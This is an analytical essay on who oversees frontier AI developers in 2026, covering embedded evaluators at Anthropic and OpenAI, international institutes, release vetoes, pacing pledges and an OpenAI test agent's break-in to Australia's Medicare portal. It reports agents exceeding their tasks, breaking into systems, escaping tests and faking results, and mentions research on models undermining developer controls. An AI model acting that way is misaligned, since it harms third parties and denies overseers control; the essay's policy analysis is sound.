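The report did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, but the incident raised expectations of outside scrutiny. METR had already proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents as well, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state that sues can ask a court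 to order the company to hand over evidence, whereas METR had to ask the company for it.

### Embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in the timing of outside tests, which had often covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the gravest risks come from a company's internal use of a model, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. A tester has to be inside the company to examine these risks.

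In September Dario Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic as part of a wider proposal on the pace of AI development. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent assessment.

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the material and report reasoned conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews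 and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

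| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not pre-approved |
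| Publication | No prior approval | Two public reports, but claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Removing information | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may explain publicly how removals affect their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. The right discourages a developer from hiding information, because readers will at least learn that something is missing.

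The OpenAI programme drew immediate criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but rightly concludes that the published terms do not meet Altman's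 promise.

Formal access also helps little if staff are afraid to talk, because an evaluator cannot easily tell when someone has decided to leave something out. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

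Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic compares its top tier to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Both arrangements provide a desk and a laptop, but a bank inspector works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot end the inspection by withdrawing an invitation.

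### The network of public institutes

Public institutes could rely less on any one company's goodwill if they worked together. Governments proposed an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

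Governments then began dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its purpose is now narrower. Members compare methods and improve the science of testing, and say less about building a common approach to safety. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. Agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking ability is also useful in itself, since governments that measure it differently will argue about the results before they discuss the risk.

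The network cannot require a developer to submit a model. Its membership also affects which rules it could help to write. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groupings. A group of the like-minded governments that signed the Seoul Declaration would have speed and expertise but little legitimacy in other countries. A worldwide body would have broad legitimacy but less speed and expertise. A group that included both the United States and China would be between the two in speed and legitimacy, and would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. The network resembles the first grouping, so its methods may have little influence in China even if they are excellent.

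### Access by permission

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can give it less access next time. It does not have to make a threat, because it can cite security, trade secrets or lack of staff, and the reason may even be true. Past access does not guarantee future access, as the UK institute found when it did not get Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its wording, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

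Voluntary access has nevertheless grown over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. Evaluators can also change a company's position without having any power over it. In May, METR (2026) published an external review of a section of Anthropic's risk report and expected the company to amend the public version as discussed in an updated review. Companies' reasons to cooperate include their reputation and the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

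Those reasons may weaken when a finding threatens a valuable release, which is also when outsiders most need the evidence. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can keep control of their models. That would undermine the EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York, which all depend on someone being able to check developers' claims.

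### Should evaluators be able to block a release?

If an evaluator finds that a model will attack strangers' computers, it seems perverse to let the company that profits from the model decide whether that matters. Competitors may also release first, so even cautious executives have a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. Giving the evaluator the power to block a release would shield the decision from that pressure. A binding test could also protect people abroad before any harm occurred.

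*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes two ways to do this. In one, several developers agree to let a single auditor test their models and to pause if any model fails. The auditor is then a principal, because the developers have promised to accept its verdict. In the other, the law requires developers to run tests and pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

The usual reply is that an evaluator with such power would lose the cooperation and neutrality that make it useful. Developers would not invite it in voluntarily, and where the law required access, they would provide only the minimum. An engineer who might informally mention a worrying result to someone at METR would refer the question to a lawyer if the answer could cost the company a billion dollars. Companies would lobby and sue the evaluator, rivals would welcome its harsher verdicts, and a developer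 that failed a test could suspect that the result reflected the tester's opinion that AI should slow down.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement over whether evaluators should have the power to block releases. Suppose 100 planned releases each have a serious hidden fault. If evaluators can only report, and staff talk to them freely, they find 80 of the faults. Developers act on half of the warnings, so 40 dangerous releases are fixed or delayed. If evaluators can block releases, they stop every release in which they find a fault, but they find fewer faults because staff are guarded. Finding 60 would prevent 20 more dangerous releases than reporting alone, while finding 30 would prevent 10 fewer. Blocking power is better when the share of those 80 faults that evaluators would still find is larger than the share of warnings that developers would have heeded anyway. Nobody knows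 either share, and the calculation leaves out harmless models that evaluators would block by mistake.

The reply's argument about lost access is weaker than its argument about lost candour, because a legislature can make access compulsory, as the EU has done. Candour is harder to secure by law, since a company can obey an order to hand over documents while its staff volunteer nothing. Legal protection for employees who speak to evaluators would help, and would be worth having under either arrangement.

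A veto over releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it did the damage during an internal test. To prevent that, an evaluator would need authority over training and internal experiments, with staff on site who could judge within hours whether to stop a run. The UK institute took three days to notice what agents were doing in its own exercise, so it is not obvious that any outside evaluator is ready to do this.

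Legitimacy is a further problem. METR is unelected, and a user in Nairobi has no more say over its staff than over OpenAI's. The UK institute answers to an elected government, but only to Britain's. British law could make the institute's approval a condition of sale in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching everywhere else. A British veto over a worldwide release would need American consent, and it is hard to imagine the Trump administration giving it.

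It would be better for one body to evaluate a system and another to decide whether it can be deployed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and the company has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Under such a system, the law would guarantee the evaluator's access and its right to publish, and a public authority would have to respond to a serious finding by a fixed date. The authority could hear the developer's side, consider the drawbacks of delay and defend its decision in court. The developer's staff might still be guarded, knowing that the authority would see the report, but the evaluator would not have to decide whether a company could launch its product.

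Foreign institutes could fit more easily into a system where an authority must answer evaluators' findings than into one based on vetoes. If the UK institute's findings on Astra had gone to an American authority with a duty to answer them, Britain would have influenced the decision without claiming the right to make it. The authority could have rejected the findings, but only by giving reasons that the institute, and anyone else with access to the model, could check.

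## Australia and the breach of its Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics website, and the government learned of it nearly three months later. Australia hosts no frontier developer, and its officials had no part in deciding how OpenAI trained or tested the agent. The government has since promised a law that would give it authority over some of what foreign developers do. The breach raises the question of whether a country harmed by a frontier system should have a say in how companies abroad test such systems.

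### From the break-in to the email

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but it got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

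OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice.

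Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had already told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". OpenAI's models had also been active on three other Australian sites. According to IT-Online, the company described the four cases as follows:

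| Body | What the models obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (the Medicare portal) | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Technical settings, logs and website metadata | Crime records of individuals |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey responses |
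| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Medical records, or anything behind access controls |

OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of this, but its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Credentials can matter more than health statistics because a thief may be able to use them to get further in. Albanese said the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network. But Australian systems had not detected the intrusion in June, and the government depended on OpenAI for much of what it knew.

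### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI had already admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed the websites without authorisation. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

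He said staff had emailed a public inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was "not good enough". OpenAI would now notify the people affected even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, which the week before had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

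OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. Australia already requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents affecting their own systems, but a developer whose agent causes an incident has no equivalent duty.

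### The government's response

Albanese set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. On 10 November he published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, though he kept the full report secret. He also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so none of these measures bound OpenAI at the start of December.

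Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties the government is considering for developers, including notifying Australia quickly of incidents, allowing independent evaluation, and maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment. Some of the announcements were firmer than the review's recommendations. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, but Albanese told reporters that companies would have to report.

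A reporting duty would have shortened the delay but not eliminated it. About 83 days passed between the break-in and the email, and for roughly 54 of them OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Even a law requiring notice within an hour of discovery could have cut the delay by only about 29 days. Real-time monitoring would have helped more because it could have shortened the period before discovery. The nine days it took the news to move through the Australian government need a different remedy, such as a contact point monitored around the clock.

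The review also suggested protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses, as existing "Limited Use" rules do for companies that share information about cyberattacks. This should encourage early reports. But if prompt reporting excused all carelessness, it would undo the penalties that Albanese has promised, so the law will have to limit how reports can be used without removing liability for the conduct they describe.

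Australia's diplomacy has been less specific. Albanese described the breach in his UN speech and called for global safeguards. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* says that Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to remain under human control, and that the United States and China did not sign. Earlier in the year, Australia renewed a cybersecurity agreement with Singapore that covers information sharing and joint exercises, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. The agreement can help one government warn the other, but neither country has a frontier developer that its government could restrain.

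### Using Australian law

Australia can punish crimes against its own computers without anyone's permission. But its main unauthorised access offences require a person to have intended the access and known it was unauthorised. They are hard to apply here because OpenAI's staff had asked for published statistics, and a court cannot convict software.

The taskforce was to consider whether the breach broke the law and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that, and no court has considered the question. Since the main victim was a government agency, the government could have reported the breach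 itself.

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem of proving intention. Prosecutors would have to show that the company developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A company would probably be guilty if it switched off the alarm that sounds when a test agent contacts an outside computer, because false alarms were slowing the work, and the agent then broke into a hospital's computer system. It would have a good defence if the alarm was on and staff stopped the agent within minutes. Most real cases will fall between these two, so the courts will need a standard of reasonable care in AI testing, which hardly exists yet.

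Privacy law offers less. It protects personal information, and on present evidence the agent took none.

Market law would give Australia more continuous control, since the new regulator could make duties a condition of doing business in the country. But Australia's market is much smaller than the EU's, so companies would lose less if they were shut out of it. Fines may not deter the largest companies either. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Australia can also apply pressure through its approval of data centres, which The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports came under closer scrutiny after the breach.

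None of these powers would stop a developer with no staff, customers or property in Australia, even though its agent could reach a server in Canberra.

### Bargaining with OpenAI

Direct bargaining produced results faster than legislation could have. Within a month of the email, OpenAI had apologised, changed its notification practice, promised a local taskforce on AI risks and begun checking its test records back to November 2025. Albanese called the company's response constructive, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, days after he had called the breach unacceptable. The early warning to New South Wales suggests that at least one of the changes took effect.

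These promises are weak because OpenAI can withdraw them. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest there, and the companies want it to relax copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. The government has refused them an exemption. If it bargained over safety and copyright together, it might get faster warnings by giving up musicians' royalties, and musicians would then pay for protection against a danger they had not caused. A legal duty to report keeps safety warnings out of any bargaining over copyright.

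### Why a claim against the United States would be difficult

Australia could also treat the breach as a matter between states. It appears not to have made a formal claim against the United States, and it would have trouble winning one under existing law.

A state is internationally responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. The law attributes to a state the conduct of its officials and agencies, even when they exceed their instructions, but generally not the conduct of a private company unless the state directs or controls it, or adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it held that American money, training and weapons for the Nicaraguan contras did not by themselves make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. The US government's connection to OpenAI's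 skin-medicine test was much more distant than its support for the contras. The order against Anthropic's models that same month showed that the US government can stop a developer, but that power does not make everything a developer does attributable to the state.

The result would probably have been different if a public laboratory had run the test. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British state, so the people its agents targeted in July have a stronger case than Services Australia for attributing the agents' actions to a state. But no tribunal has yet decided how the rules apply to an agent that nobody ordered to act.

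Due diligence provides a second route. The claimant argues only that the state failed to take reasonable steps against harm from its territory, not that the state did the harm itself. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the same court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, without establishing who had laid them. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. In June 2026 the US government had no comparable knowledge, because OpenAI itself did not know what its agent had done. Knowledge is an awkward test for AI because a government can more easily say that it was unaware if it never requires developers to report anything. After the disclosures of July and September, though, the US government could hardly claim that such breaches were unforeseeable.

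Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace, and those that accept it usually apply it only to serious harm. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. That was a fair description of what happened to people's data, but it would not help Australia argue that the harm was serious enough for the duty to apply.

Australia's last obstacle would be proving its claim. OpenAI has admitted to the intrusion, so Australia does not have to identify the intruder, often the hardest part of a hacking case. But it would have to prove what American officials knew and which precautions they should have required. The best evidence of what the agent did is on OpenAI's computers. No court could hear a claim between the two governments unless the United States consented.

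A diplomatic request would be more realistic. The United States has promised to warn China about AI incidents through a channel that Australia cannot use, and Australia could reasonably ask for at least the same. The timing would be bad, because American officials and technology firms already resent Australia's ban on social media for children under 16.

### Does injury give a country a say?

The argument for giving Australia a role in setting the rules is that an Australian agency had to deal with the consequences of OpenAI's decision about how closely to monitor its agents. American law left that decision to the company. Fewer countries would qualify for a role if they had to show actual injury rather than exposure to possible harm, and actual injury is easier to establish. Dealing with an injury also gives a government practical knowledge of what went wrong, which the people who wrote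 the original rules may lack.

There is some precedent for cross-border harm leading to rules for a foreign plant as well as compensation. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that Canada was responsible and prescribed how the company had to operate the smelter in future. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal dealt with one smelter whose fumes kept reaching the same valley.

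The worst difficulty for the argument that harmed countries should get a vote is that an AI agent can cause harm anywhere. Australia suffered the breach because somebody's test question was about Victoria. Had the question been about Portugal, the agent might have broken into a website in Lisbon, and Portugal would now have the claim to a vote. A rule for testing has to protect the next victim, whom nobody can identify, and the last victim has no special authority to speak for it. Choosing rule-makers by injury would give power to the unlucky, and perhaps to those with the weakest defences. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, notes that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's defences. Including everyone who might be next would mean including every country with a computer network, and the problem of too many vetoes would return.

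Giving injured governments a vote would also discourage developers from disclosing breaches. OpenAI found this breach in its own records, and it might search less carefully if each discovery gave another government a say in its training decisions.

This objection defeats the case for giving Australia a vote on general testing rules, but not the rest of its claim. As the injured party, Australia can fairly expect prompt warning, access to the records of the breach and a part in the investigation. It can also ask for assurances that OpenAI has fixed the particular failure. International law already lets an injured state seek such assurances from the state responsible. Australian officials also have unusually good evidence to offer on the design of a warning system, because they saw a message about a break-in at a national health agency sit unread in a public inbox for a day and a half.

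## Developers that set rules for one another

OpenAI alone decided how closely to watch the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Developers make many such decisions, and some decisions work as rules for people who never agreed to them. A company chooses when to release a model, who may use it and which requests the model will refuse. Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model with a given dangerous ability.

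Developers make some of these rules jointly, so the external actors that shape a developer's rules can include its competitors. If Google and Anthropic agreed that neither would train a larger model without a safety check, each would gain a say in what the other may build. Their customers, smaller developers and foreign governments would have to accept the agreement too.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

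In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that ENISA later tried to obtain. It was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. According to an opinion piece in UN Today, the company gave access and usage credits to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions, and went without the revenue from a general release. No government had required these steps, and no international body supervised them.

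The chosen organisations gained time to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. A browser company could use the model to find and repair weaknesses, which would also make its users in Nairobi safer once they installed the update. But a Kenyan bank that had written its own payment software could not use the model to check it, and had to hope that Anthropic would widen access before criminals got a comparable tool.

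Governments also had to ask for access. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June, about two months after the launch, that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on Mythos. The Commission had to negotiate for access to the model even though it was about to gain the power to fine Anthropic.

Anthropic chose which organisations could test the preview, and in the first weeks that was probably the best arrangement available. It knew what the model could do, and a long consultation would have given attackers time to catch up. The case for leaving the choice to Anthropic had weakened by June, when many more organisations were testing the preview. Anthropic could then have published its criteria and let national cybersecurity agencies nominate candidates, since they know which hospitals and water companies in their countries run fragile systems, which Anthropic probably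 does not. It could still have refused any candidate that could not keep the model secure.

### Joint promises before 2026

Developers' first joint promises were about testing. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. Independent experts would do some of the testing, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

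Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members exchange safety research and information about threats. If one company discovers a new way of tricking models into giving dangerous answers, for example, it can warn the others. The forum cannot order a member to test or withhold anything, so it mainly supports companies that make their own decisions.

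At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

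This promise to stop is stronger on paper than anything the governments signed at the same summit, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. A company could keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees cannot commit their employers to anything, but they have some leverage. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) points out that AI researchers are scarce and in demand, and that Google's staff pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme.

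Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, had sped up since the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which he said had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the whole internet.

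Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks one or two extra years of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. But if developers spent that time improving their products while they waited to train the next model, the world would reach the same danger later without being much better prepared.

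The first of the essay's three steps was Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and it was the only step that committed anyone to anything. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, suggests what such a limit might look like. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate of success, it would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer trained it further. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

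Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The essay proposed no figure, so agreeing with it did not commit anyone to a slower pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

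On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, and the company has not promised to keep them.

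The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely powerful systems. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that process. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants Congress to require, would add 360 to 540 days. Either total would be smaller if engineers used the waits for other work that the next model needed anyway.

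*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also says that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Six weeks can hurt a company in that position and still give safety researchers very little time. A firm acting alone can hardly avoid this problem, since a delay long enough to help the researchers could leave it behind the leaders.

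### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the two essays, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president and President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix the problems.

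Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign the accord, and no foreign developer is a party to it. The signatories did not promise to slow down, or to withhold a model that fails an assessment. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the instruction to the industry as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. Each company therefore chooses who examines it.

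The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, rules first drafted by six companies would apply to their competitors.

| Text | What it commits anyone to do | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
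|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signatories publish safety frameworks and do not develop or deploy models whose risks exceed their own thresholds | Each company | Leading signatories have published frameworks, but Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Amodei has taken up its phrase |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | The evaluators, on terms agreed with the company | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. The companies have announced no joint limit on pace |
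| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signatories set up the four layers of control | Internal teams, and an outside evaluator that the company chooses | The accord remains voluntary, and Amodei is asking Congress for a binding law |

The accord resembles the promises companies made in 2023, which also included outside testing. Companies have since become more specific about what evaluators may see, but there is still no agreed penalty for a signatory that breaks its promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a flagrant breach might lead to a case, though a foreign government would have no part in bringing it.

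### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

A developer can easily take back a promise, as Anthropic has shown. In the first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

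A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and four others carry on, dangerous models will still arrive almost as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over how people build them. But the new condition removes the protection when people are most likely to need it, because developers take the greatest risks in a close race, where nobody has a significant lead.

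The change is also in tension with the commitment Anthropic made in Seoul, which had no exception for companies with strong rivals. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has not crossed them, and no outsider has the authority to decide whether it is right.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model although no rival had promised to do the same. The company therefore sometimes holds back when it doesn't have to, and the February change is poor evidence that its concern about safety is insincere. But Anthropic made both decisions by itself, which is a problem for outsiders. A government in Canberra or Brussels that had planned around the original pledge had no right to object when the company changed it, and has no right to insist on the present delay either.

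### Should rival developers be principals?

Developers know more about frontier training than anyone else, and they can act immediately without waiting for a law, as Anthropic did when it began its 14-day wait. If the five or six leading companies all followed a rule, it would also apply to their models everywhere, including in countries that could never have obtained such terms themselves.

Companies can also influence one another without any agreement, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. This is Amodei's own account of his company's success, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer. It works best for practices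 that recruits can see and that cost little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race for its example to count, which encourages everyone to race harder. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the influence is not worth this added pressure if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate.

The best-known argument against letting AI companies set rules for one another is that they would use the rules against competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing AI development. A limit on every company's progress keeps the leader ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules would crush new companies, and Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, makes a similar complaint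 in Freedom Bunker. More broadly, *The Silicon Valley Effect* argues that the largest AI companies shape the law to protect their business and draw attention away from the harm they do.

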